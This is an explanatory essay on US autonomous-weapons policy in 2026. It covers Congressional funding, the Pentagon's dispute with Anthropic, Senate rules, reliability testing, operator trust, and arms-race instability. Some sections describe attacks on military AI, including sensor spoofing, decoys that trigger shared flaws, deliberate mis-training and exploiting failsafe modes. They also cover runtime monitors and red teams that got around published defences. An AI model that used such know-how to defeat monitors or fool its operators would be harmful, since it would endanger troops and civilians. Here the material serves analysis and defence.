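Congress has not approved anything close to the request. Only $1 billion of it was in the ordinary budget, and the administration wanted the rest through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) reported that none of the congressional spending bills included that money. Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) reported that talks about a smaller reconciliation package took place in August, but Defense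 Daily quoted Senator Mitch McConnell as saying it was "safe to conclude" that no such bill would pass.

In June the House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the group, which would be more than four times its previous budget but less than 2% of the request. The vote is poor evidence that lawmakers object to autonomous weapons, because the committee matched the ordinary part of the request and left out all $350 billion that the administration wanted through reconciliation, which was for shipyards and factories as well as drones.

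Even the $1 billion was not law when the fiscal year began. The Congressional Research Service (2026) recorded on 3 September that Congress had not passed the annual defence policy act, and there was no full-year spending act either. Congress instead passed a stopgap which, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, holds most programmes at 2026 levels until 11 December and bars the Pentagon from starting new production. At its 2026 rate, the group would receive about $45 million for those ten weeks.

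Reorganisation has gone faster, because Hegseth can order much of it himself. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that by early July Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with powers over buying and training like those of a military service. He also announced new career paths for specialists in robotic warfare. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command.

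The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, and a team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to get it working. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the team's leaders had given themselves until 4 December to send guidance to the armed forces, until the end of the year to consult Congress about the command's powers, and until 7 January to send the president a nominee for commander. The new command needs legislation, but the team's memo says that if Congress does not pass it, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

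Congress may well cooperate, since a Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June. The command might also outlast the rest of the policy, because it is meant to produce trained specialists and good organisation, which rivals can't easily copy. But these take years to build, so they fit poorly with a strategy that measures progress every month.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy gave officials 180 days to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused the clause. The Pentagon wanted to change Anthropic's contract to remove safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

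Anthropic's objection on weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the best current models were not reliable enough to run them. He added that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

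The Pentagon's argument was about who decides how the military uses AI. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes the Pentagon's resistance to any restrictions beyond the law, and officials hold that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. This position makes practical sense, because a commander can't plan around a tool that its maker might withdraw in the middle of a war, and few people would want a software company to decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. But whether the software is good enough for a lawful use is a separate question, which the Pentagon's argument doesn't address.

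On 27 February Hegseth directed the government to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March. The Pentagon quickly signed an agreement with its competitor OpenAI that allows any lawful use and refers to existing policy on human control. The protection this reference provides depends on whether it means the policy as it stood in February or the policy as later revised. Even the existing policy lets senior officials approve weapons that choose their own targets.

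The June memorandum then turned the Pentagon's position in the dispute into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed. Meanwhile, the armed forces had been relying heavily on the company they were trying to exclude. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

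Part of the trouble was that the two sides had not agreed on what "fully autonomous weapon" meant. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the revised Directive to include an update that fixes this. Human Rights Watch describes Anthropic's red line as covering weapons that select and engage targets "with no human involvement". The Directive's definition requires only that there be no *further* involvement after activation, so it plainly covers the radar-hunting Harpy. Anthropic's red line may not cover the Harpy, because a crew decides where and when to launch it.

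### What the Senate committee proposed

On 10 June, five days after the president's memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence policy act with rules for autonomous weapons. The committee has a Republican majority, but the rules largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Liang notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

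The draft would put the Directive's review process and its "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, where no Pentagon board could waive them. It is also more specific about what that judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon would need a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of target. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses in one repository. The draft would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

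The rule on intervention could clash with the strongest military reason for autonomy. Commanders want drones that keep going after jamming cuts the link, and an operator without a link can't stop them. Designers could comply in part, for instance with a timer that disarms the drone after ten minutes or a boundary it may not cross. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill by Mark Kelly from which the committee borrowed, qualifies a similar requirement with "when appropriate given system design". The effect of the rule would depend largely on whether a final law kept that qualification and how the Pentagon interpreted it.

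The House committee's shorter version tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the Directive, but lets the department decide more of the answers itself.

### Counting deployments or counting results

The main criticism of the policy is that speed of adoption measures activity rather than performance. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast projects deploy and told officials to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables". Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomy face a review of their funding. A programme can meet all these requirements even if its drones rarely hit their targets. Suppose one unit flies 1,000 sorties with software that it updates every two weeks and hits 200 targets, while another flies 600 sorties with older software and hits 300. The first unit would rank higher on speed of adoption even though the second is fighting better.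 Officers will tend to improve the figures they know their superiors watch.

Supporters of the strategy answer that speed produces the evidence about performance. Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact", and said that these, together with usage figures, would largely decide which programmes get money. Success is supposed to come from continuous experiments in the field, with operators reporting back within days and small teams competing on published results. On this account, the department learns more from a drone that soldiers try in March and reject in April than from one that spends two years in development, and soldiers have strong reasons of their own to reject equipment that doesn't work.

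This answer works well for faults that operators can see. A pilot knows the same day whether a drone reached its target. It works less well when a weapon strikes out of contact and nobody checks what it hit, or when a fault stays hidden until an enemy learns to trigger it. Soldiers may then keep trusting a faulty system because they have seen no sign of the fault.

The strategy does not define mission impact. It also leaves the Chief Digital and AI Office to devise the measure, though that office has a stake in the result because Hegseth told it to speed up delivery. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing check weapons against "adaptive adversaries". The administration's 2027 budget request would cut that testing office's funding by two-thirds, while asking for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

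## The argument for proving reliability before fielding

Those who want autonomous weapons proven reliable before fielding worry about the same enemies as those who want them fielded quickly. They argue that an army that fields a weapon before understanding its faults leaves the enemy to find them and choose when to exploit them.

Software makes this worse, because every copy of a weapon runs the same program. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones and each has a 5% chance of breaking down on any given day. About 50 break down each day for unrelated reasons, and the commander can plan around the loss. Now suppose the drones rarely break down but share a flaw that a certain kind of decoy triggers. Their test record looks much better, but the whole fleet may fail at once when the enemy uses the decoys.

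This worry is about as old as the Directive. Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013), in *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*, surveyed planning documents from the Pentagon, the armed services and other federal agencies. They concluded that before anyone released such machines in a war zone, commanders and lawmakers wanted some assurance that the machines would not "become a new threat themselves".

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study supports both camps. The Board wanted faster adoption, but it also warned that a loss of public confidence in autonomous systems, especially lethal ones, might derail the whole effort. A bad accident could then delay adoption longer than testing would have.

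### Six barriers to trust

The Defense Science Board listed six things that can undermine trust in even a carefully designed machine. It described them mostly in general terms, so most of the battlefield examples that follow are invented.

Machines sense and reason differently from people. A soldier can recognize a parked ambulance by the red cross on its side, while a drone with only a heat sensor detects a warm engine and a body of the right length. The drone's identifications may match the soldier's for nine targets in a row, leaving the soldier unaware that it can't detect paint when the tenth is an ambulance.

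A machine may also lack information about its own condition or surroundings. The Board's examples include a low battery, ice on a wing and false GPS signals. Suppose a commander confines a drone to a zone five kilometres wide, and the enemy's false signals shift its apparent position by six kilometres. The drone's navigation system shows it inside the zone, but it is actually searching for targets over friendly troops.

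The Board's third heading covers four properties that machines often lack. People need to be able to observe what a machine is doing, predict what it will do next, redirect or stop it, and find out afterwards why it acted as it did. For example, a robotic vehicle might swerve behind the nearest wall whenever it detects gunfire. If nobody has told the soldiers already sheltering there to expect this, the vehicle could hit them. If it kept no record, engineers can't tell whether the sensor, the map or the rule was at fault, and the army must either stop using the fleet or risk another collision.

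According to the Board, many of the automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s happened because the crew and the automation lacked clear shared goals. In one example, the crew was trying to continue an approach while the flight computer was trying to abandon it. Something similar might happen when a commander sends a swarm to keep an air-defence radar quiet while aircraft pass. The radar crew switches the radar off, which is all the commander wanted. But the software counts only destroyed radars as successes, so the swarm leaves to attack another one, and the crew switches the first back on while the aircraft are in range.

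Poor interfaces slow operators down. If a drone flies at 30 metres a second and the operator needs eight seconds to find the abort command in a menu, the drone covers 240 metres before it receives the order, which may be more than the distance to the target.

Machines that keep learning raise a different problem because they change after testing ends. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. In a dry summer, it might refuse to use the only track to a unit that needs ammunition. New experience can also overwrite nearly all of a system's original training, and the lessons for rare but important situations are particularly at risk. An enemy can exploit this continued learning by staging misleading events that, in the Board's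 term, "mis-train" the machine.

These barriers call for different remedies. Better screens and joint training can reduce problems with interfaces and goals. The difference in sensing is partly an advantage, because a heat sensor may find a tank that a soldier would miss under a camouflage net. The Board pointed out that the most tempting general remedy, having a person stand by to take over, has been a major problem throughout the history of automation. People who are busy with something else are bad at suddenly taking control and working out what has gone wrong.

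### What an enemy can do to autonomous weapons

The Defense Science Board (2020) returned to the subject in a report on counter-autonomy, which the report's public summary defines as anything that could make an autonomous system fail in its mission. This includes shooting the system down, confusing its sensors, corrupting its data, breaking into its software and making its operators lose trust in it. Partly autonomous systems are vulnerable too, because any autonomous function gives an enemy something to attack.

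Attacking the operators' trust may be the easiest method. An enemy who can fool a drone on one flight in 50 gains little direct military advantage, but if those few failures persuade a brigade to stop using its drones, the enemy has stopped the other 49 flights as well. Calibrated trust is a defence against this kind of attack, because operators who know when the drone is likely to fail can ground it in those conditions and keep using it in others.

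Safety features can be weak points. In its 2016 study, the Board gave the example of a mode that sends a drone back to base when something goes wrong. An enemy who learns what triggers this mode can use it to send the drone away without shooting it down.

The 2020 task force struggled to find American counter-autonomy programmes other than the many that deal with drones. It wanted the Pentagon to appoint a senior official for counter-autonomy, separate from the head of autonomy but with equal authority, so that the two would think independently. It also wanted exercises to include an opposing force that imitates an enemy's autonomous systems. The summary shows many ways to attack these systems but gives no success rates. A real enemy would still have to find a fault and exploit it under fire, usually with less access to the weapon than its testers have.

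Senator Gallego's letter to Hegseth, dated 12 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), concerns deception with a political purpose. Gallego asked six questions and requested answers within two weeks. They included whether the Pentagon had assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to allied territory, and how it was balancing rapid adoption against manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". He also asked what safeguards protect American troops and civilians in host countries, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

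Gallego cited no case of a rival provoking such an incident. If a rival did, the public would learn immediately that an American weapon had killed people, while evidence of tampering might take weeks to emerge, if it emerged at all.

False intelligence can also lead a human pilot to bomb the wrong building, and Gallego's questions covered semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets. With a fully autonomous weapon, though, there may be nobody to look at the target just before the strike and notice something odd.

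### How engineers look for faults

Trust-enabling research aims to find such weaknesses before an enemy does, and to help operators recognise the ones that remain. Engineers can't test every possible combination of weather, terrain, bystanders, threats and friendly forces, because there are billions to trillions of them, according to the Pentagon's guidebook.

Testers therefore run thousands of random but realistic missions in a simulator to find the conditions in which performance changes sharply. They then fly a sample of those missions for real, both to test the weapon and to check the simulator's accuracy. The Board warned that some Pentagon programmes let their computer models fall out of date as the design changed. When that happens, a good result in simulation may not apply to the current design.

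The guidebook recommends certifying a system task by task, much as armed forces qualify trainees. A supply vehicle might first qualify for marked roads in daylight, then for night driving, and only later for open country. The army can then use the vehicle early, but only for the tasks it has qualified for. The European Defence Agency sets out a ten-step process that runs from first principles through research and proof of principle to the development of whole systems.

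**Red teams** are independent groups that attack their own side's system as an enemy would. The Board wanted them involved from the first sketch of a weapon until it was fielded, because early on they can stop a bad idea before much money is spent on it. Independence matters because designers are poor judges of their own defences. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues took 13 published methods of protecting AI models from deliberately misleading inputs and got around all of them, although the inventors had tried to test them against determined attackers. Tramèr's group chose these 13 as instructive examples, so the result doesn't mean that every defence fails.

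DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on this problem. Its GARD programme developed ways to protect AI from deception and released testing tools to the public. DARPA launched SABER in 2025 to build a red team for battlefield AI systems. Red teaming also has an offensive use. The Board noted that faults in one's own systems may reveal similar faults in an opponent's.

**Runtime monitors** watch a system while it operates and step in when it leaves the conditions engineers have tested it for. On a drone, for example, complicated software does the flying while a much simpler program checks the drone's height, position, sensor readings and intended actions against limits. If the drone crosses a limit, the monitor hands control to a basic backup, which might hold the drone in position, fly it home or disarm its warhead. The Board described a more ambitious version, in which the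 robot runs each command through an onboard simulator before carrying it out. This could also catch malicious commands.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tested the idea on an aircraft that used a neural network to steer itself along a taxiway. The monitors kept the system safe even though the network had defects. A taxiway is an easy place to do this because the limits are obvious and the safe response is to stop. According to the guidebook, it is a significant challenge to define the limits of safe operation when many conditions interact, and to check them in real time.

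False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a drone leaves its tested conditions on 50 missions out of 1,000, and its monitor catches 90% of these but raises a false alarm on 5% of the normal missions. The monitor would give 45 correct warnings and about 48 false ones. More than half of the warnings would be wrong, so operators may start to ignore them despite the 90% detection rate.

**Audit records** help after something has gone wrong. The Board wanted a tamper-proof, understandable record of a machine's actions and the reasons for its decisions. It noted that the Navy's Aegis combat system had gained a second processor that can record data for later analysis and let operators see what a new function would do before it goes live. It is fairly easy to record what a neural network received and did, but much harder to record why, since even the designers may be unable to explain a particular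 choice (Krause, 2021, *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*).

### What 3,000 clean trials would prove

Testers can calculate how many trials they need to support a claim about reliability. Suppose a weapon fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

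(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. To show that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 3 days |
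| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |

If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the testers need roughly 4,700 trials in total to bring it back below 1 in 1,000.

Reliable weapons can also fail the test. Suppose a drone's true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, twice as good as the requirement. It would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A rule that allows no failures would therefore hold back most drones of this quality, which is a real drawback of insisting on proof and a fair objection from those who want to field weapons quickly.

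**Software updates** weaken test evidence because it strictly applies only to the version tested. An army that flies ten trials a day and updates its software every two weeks gets 140 trials of each version. Even if the system passes them all, its failure rate could still be as high as 2%. The type of change determines how much of the older evidence still applies. A new map display probably has no effect on target recognition, but retraining the recognition network could alter any part of its behaviour. For this reason the Board recommended building software in separate modules, so that engineers can replace one without retesting everything. A system that learns in the field changes even without an update, and the guidebook calls test results for such systems "only a snapshot".

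The January strategy makes this harder, since it calls for new AI models within 30 days of public release. Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the services routinely take three to six months or more just to authorise software for their networks. They also have no common standard for how much test evidence is enough, so the Navy need not accept a result from the Air Force. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive some of the paperwork, but that wouldn't supply the missing trials.

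**An adapting enemy** weakens the evidence from trials more than an update does. The formula holds only if the trials resemble wartime conditions, and an enemy will try to change those conditions. Suppose a drone always fails when it sees a particular pattern, which appears by chance in 1 trial in 10,000. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 trials will not reveal the flaw. If the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every vehicle, the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 100%, even though the drone has not changed.

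More trials of the same kind would be an inefficient way to find this fault. A red team looking for such patterns might find it in a week. Clean trials are good evidence about accidents and weather, but evidence about an enemy has to come mostly from people who try to make the weapon fail. A million simulated flights don't solve the problem either, because they support a very low failure rate only under the conditions the programmers simulated.

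Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, separates trust in a machine's performance from trust in its moral qualities, and observes that a weapon might reliably find and hit vehicles without taking account of nearby civilians. A test that counts only hits would fail a drone for holding fire because a school bus had stopped beside the target, and pass one that fired anyway. Three thousand clean trials scored this way could show that a weapon is reliable even if it consistently fires when civilians are nearby.

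### Do operators trust machines too much or too little?

Even a well-tested weapon can cause harm if its operator accepts bad advice (automation bias) or ignores good advice (algorithm aversion). Surveys about attitudes to AI are a poor guide to either error, because people with ten seconds to decide may not act as they told a researcher they would.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured behaviour instead. In May 2025 they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten timed identifications. In most of these, the cadet then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing,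 and they chose at random whether the advice was right.

The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from an earlier survey in nine countries. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the comparison group, do not overlap.

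The difference is substantial, but the researchers say they can't prove that military training caused it. They surveyed the public in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI's confident mistakes, and the cadets three years later. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and so had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which is some evidence against skill as the explanation, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

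The results on excessive distrust are harder to interpret. Kahn and her co-authors report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They counted a rejection whenever the AI was right and the person did not switch answers. But the number of trials in this analysis almost exactly matches the number expected from all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, much of the measured rejection was agreement, and the study is weak evidence on whether cadets trust AI too little.

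The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, in 8.5% of cases against 4.6%. The young people in the public sample hardly responded to the description. In the experiment the description had no connection with accuracy, so the cadets gained nothing by relying on it. In an army, relying on such a label would be sensible, provided that it is honest. If officers trust a weapon more because someone certified it, certifying it hastily is worse than not certifying it at all.

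Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn based a 2024 study on the nine-country survey, which used the same task with 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, China and Russia, although the Chinese and Russian samples covered only city dwellers. They found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most background. This pattern is plausible and suggests that a short introductory course could make operators worse. However, the evidence is thin for people who understand the technology well, since Kahn and colleagues report that only 25 of the 9,000 answered the knowledge questions correctly.

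More reliable machines may make over-trust more common. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people make more such errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has watched a drone make 500 correct identifications is unlikely to examine the next one closely. Proving reliability therefore doesn't remove the need for monitors and training, and may increase it.

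Measuring trust among soldiers in the field has proved difficult. In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways to assure that AI systems are trustworthy and to measure whether troops trust them appropriately. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng et al., 2025) describes the Army's part of this work. The researchers used questionnaires, group discussions and body cameras to collect data from 114 soldiers at six events, which ranged from a tabletop war game to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots.

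The soldiers had some reasons to distrust the equipment. One live-fire exercise ended when all three drones had broken. An armed robot malfunctioned after only four of six soldiers had adjusted its sights and completed a round of practice.

The questionnaire had problems too. When the team analysed the answers statistically, the questions did not group together as they should if they all measured trust. Some were also confusing or asked two things at once. The team concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust and was still analysing the rest of the data, so the Army could not yet reliably tell whether a particular platoon trusted its drones too much. Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, suggest that older questionnaires fit poorly partly because their designers usually had in mind a person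 supervising a machine in a single setting, whereas newer systems change and work alongside people.

CaTE has also issued guidance for engineers. In *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI*, Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues (2025) advise development teams on how to promote trustworthiness when they select and prepare data.

Britain spent £33 million on its Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. In a review for the programme, Krause found that trust in such systems was underdeveloped among the armed forces and little researched. He also described a trade-off for designers. If they give a weak system a lot of freedom, people may trust it too much, but if they give a capable one very little, people will underuse it. In Australia, government defence scientists worked with the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre on *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, published in 2021. It gives project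 teams a checklist, a table for recording risks and a plan for documenting how they have dealt with legal and ethical problems. These tools help organise the work, but they don't measure how troops behave.

### If testing can never be complete

One objection is that no test programme can cover trillions of situations and an enemy who keeps inventing new ones. Requiring proof of reliability could then block autonomous weapons permanently, while less cautious rivals field theirs. Wood accepts that testing has this limit. He defines an AI system as one that adapts to its surroundings with incomplete knowledge, so some unpredictability will probably always remain.

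Most people who want more testing aren't asking for certainty. Armies train and examine new lieutenants, then give them small responsibilities before larger ones, without proving that they will act well in every situation. The Defense Science Board suggested this model as a starting point for machines that learn. The comparison has limits, because lieutenants have common sense that machines lack, and a flaw in one machine's software can appear in 1,000 copies at the same time.

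Wood prefers to compare the operator to a dog handler, who knows what a particular dog can do, decides when to release it and is responsible for what happens. The comparison works well for a soldier working beside a robot, but less well when a drone is 20 kilometres away and out of contact.

In that case the important human decisions come before launch. A monograph from the US Army War College Press (2026) argues that the Pentagon should define appropriate human judgment for the whole process of an attack and stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Commanders can limit where a weapon searches, for how long and for what kind of target. A drone that searches an empty stretch of sea for warships for 20 minutes needs far less proof of reliability than one that searches for trucks near a town all day, because much less can go wrong.

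The amount of evidence needed can also depend on how widely commanders plan to use the weapon. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. If a commander plans 50 attacks in open desert, that bound means at most one failure in every two such operations on average, probably with no civilians nearby. For 10,000 attacks around cities, it allows an average of 100 failures, so evidence that is good enough for the desert plan could be far from adequate for this one.

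Militaries could field a weapon in small numbers under tight limits, and relax the limits as results come in. *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (Davidovic and Regan, 2023) reaches a similar position from the ethics of war, arguing that testing should continue from "cradle to grave". This gradual approach also gives supporters of rapid fielding much of what they want, since soldiers get the weapon early and engineers learn from its use. But someone has to collect the results and have the authority to stop the expansion if the results are bad.

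Limited fielding also has a military drawback. After a small first deployment, the enemy knows what is coming and has time to prepare decoys before the rest arrive. A commander may therefore prefer to test a weapon in secret and hold it back until there are enough to make a difference, although its first use against an enemy will then also be its largest.

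## The argument that the competition is the main danger

A government that hides a new weapon until it has thousands leaves its rivals to guess how many it has, and frightened rivals tend to overestimate. Some critics of autonomous weapons think this mutual fear is more dangerous than any faulty drone. They argue that all the countries involved could end up less safe even if every government acted sensibly and every weapon worked as designed.

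Altmann and Sauer (2017) make this argument most fully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They expect autonomous weapons to repeat a Cold War pattern, in which an arms race produced weapons that made crises more dangerous. For example, a missile with ten warheads could destroy perhaps five enemy missiles in their silos, at two warheads per silo, but only if it was launched before the enemy destroyed it. Both superpowers therefore had more reason to fire early than when each missile carried one warhead.

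### Pressure to cut testing

Paul Scharre argued in "Killer Apps" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2019) that the main danger for each country is the perception of an AI race, rather than falling behind in one, because that perception will prompt everyone to rush unsafe systems into service. The perception doesn't have to be accurate, since a government that wrongly believes its rival will soon field a drone swarm has the same reason to skip testing as one that is right.

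In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, testers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. In April 2000 this condition caused an Osprey to crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than "making sure we'd done all the testing we could".

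The Osprey shows that armed forces cut tests to meet deadlines, but its deadline came from a budget, so it is weak evidence that fear of a rival has the same effect. Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 is better evidence, because in it he declared a race and listed testing among the "blockers" to remove. Even so, a "race to the bottom" on safety, in Scharre's phrase, requires the other side to respond by cutting its own tests, and Russia and China keep their testing secret.

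Slow bureaucracy offers only limited protection against unsafe weapons. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Armed forces are also used to accidents, which caused nearly a third of all deaths of American service members between 2006 and 2020. However, commanders want weapons they can control, which Scharre considers a real pressure towards safety.

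If shoddy testing were the only problem, good testing would solve it. The other dangers would remain even if every weapon passed.

### Machines that react to each other

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe crisis in which two countries' drone swarms patrol close to each other. The software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack and may lose the swarm if it waits. It could mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and return fire when no one has attacked.

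Rules that are sensible on their own can also combine badly. Suppose one navy programs its drones to swerve whenever another aircraft comes within 500 metres. The other navy's drones treat a sudden swerve as the start of an attack and jam the radio of the aircraft that made it. The first navy's drones treat jamming as an attack and open fire. A gust of wind that pushes two opposing drones close together could then lead to gunfire within three seconds, before an officer on either side has looked at a screen. Every drone would have worked as designed, and neither navy could have been sure of finding the problem in testing, because neither had the other's software.

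Something similar has happened in commerce. In April 2011 two sellers' pricing programs, reacting to each other, drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. One program set its price just below the other's, while the other set its price about 27% above the first's. Each round raised both prices by roughly 27%, enough to take a $100 book to about $23 million after 52 rounds. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

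In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped send American share prices into a sudden collapse, which stopped after automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading. Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) of a military equivalent, a "flash war". Scharre, Altmann and Sauer all point out that two countries on the edge of war have no authority like the one that can halt trading for everyone on a stock exchange.

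During the Cold War, early-warning systems reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening, once because of sunlight reflected off clouds and once because someone had loaded a training tape. Missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and this delay did much to prevent escalation because it gave people time to check the warnings.

The comparison with markets is imperfect because a trading program can repeat a mistake thousands of times with almost no resources, whereas a drone that has fired its missile has to go home for another. A clash between two patrols might end within a minute because both had run out of ammunition, and political leaders would then have hours to decide what to do. Runaway interaction could start shooting by accident, but it would lead to war only with a further cause of escalation, such as software that also has authority to send reinforcements, or a stray shot that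 sinks a ship with 200 people aboard. The risk therefore depends heavily on how much force commanders put under automatic control, and ship-defence guns that shoot only at incoming missiles add little to it.

### Reasons to strike first

Altmann and Sauer also expect autonomous weapons to tempt governments into deliberate attacks. An attacker would risk few of its own people, the drones would be cheap, and swarms coming from many directions at once would be hard to stop. They accept that none of these features is new by itself, but they think the combination gives an advantage to whoever attacks first.

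The size of that advantage depends on how the defender stores its weapons. Suppose each side has 1,000 drones, and one side launches 200, of which 50 get through. If the defender keeps its drones in a few warehouses and each hit destroys 15, it has 250 left against the attacker's 800. If it has scattered them so that each hit destroys only one, it has 950 left, and the attack has put the attacker behind. Small drones are easier to scatter than bombers, so autonomy could make some crises safer than they were when bombers sat on crowded airfields. But drones still need launchers, batteries and command posts, which are harder to hide.

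The stakes are highest where swarms threaten nuclear forces. Altmann and Sauer suggest that small drones could attack the antennas and sensors these forces depend on, and that autonomous vehicles could put missile submarines at risk. Even if an attacker had little confidence that this would work, the possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is mostly about AI far more capable than the software in a drone, but part of its argument applies to weapons too. Governments can't count AI the way they count ships and missiles, so two countries may disagree about which is stronger and go to war with both expecting to win. A country that thinks its rival is about to pull ahead also has a reason to fight now, while it still has a chance.

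Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even very advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power, because the defender could use countermeasures. They reply that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch. They are right, but if the fear is mistaken, convincing leaders that their submarines are safe from attack may reduce the danger more than slowing down work on drones.

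### A lower political cost of war

In 2016, the Defense Science Board counted keeping soldiers out of harm's way among the benefits of autonomy. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expect this same benefit to lead to more wars, because a government that loses machines instead of soldiers faces less opposition at home. They expect this even on the generous assumption that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than human soldiers do.

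Autonomous weapons could increase total deaths even if they reduced deaths in each war, because governments might start more wars. If the weapons halved the number of people killed in a typical war but governments started three times as many wars, the total would rise by half. The effect would get stronger as the weapons improved, since better machines replace more soldiers, so making autonomous weapons trustworthy might not make them safe.

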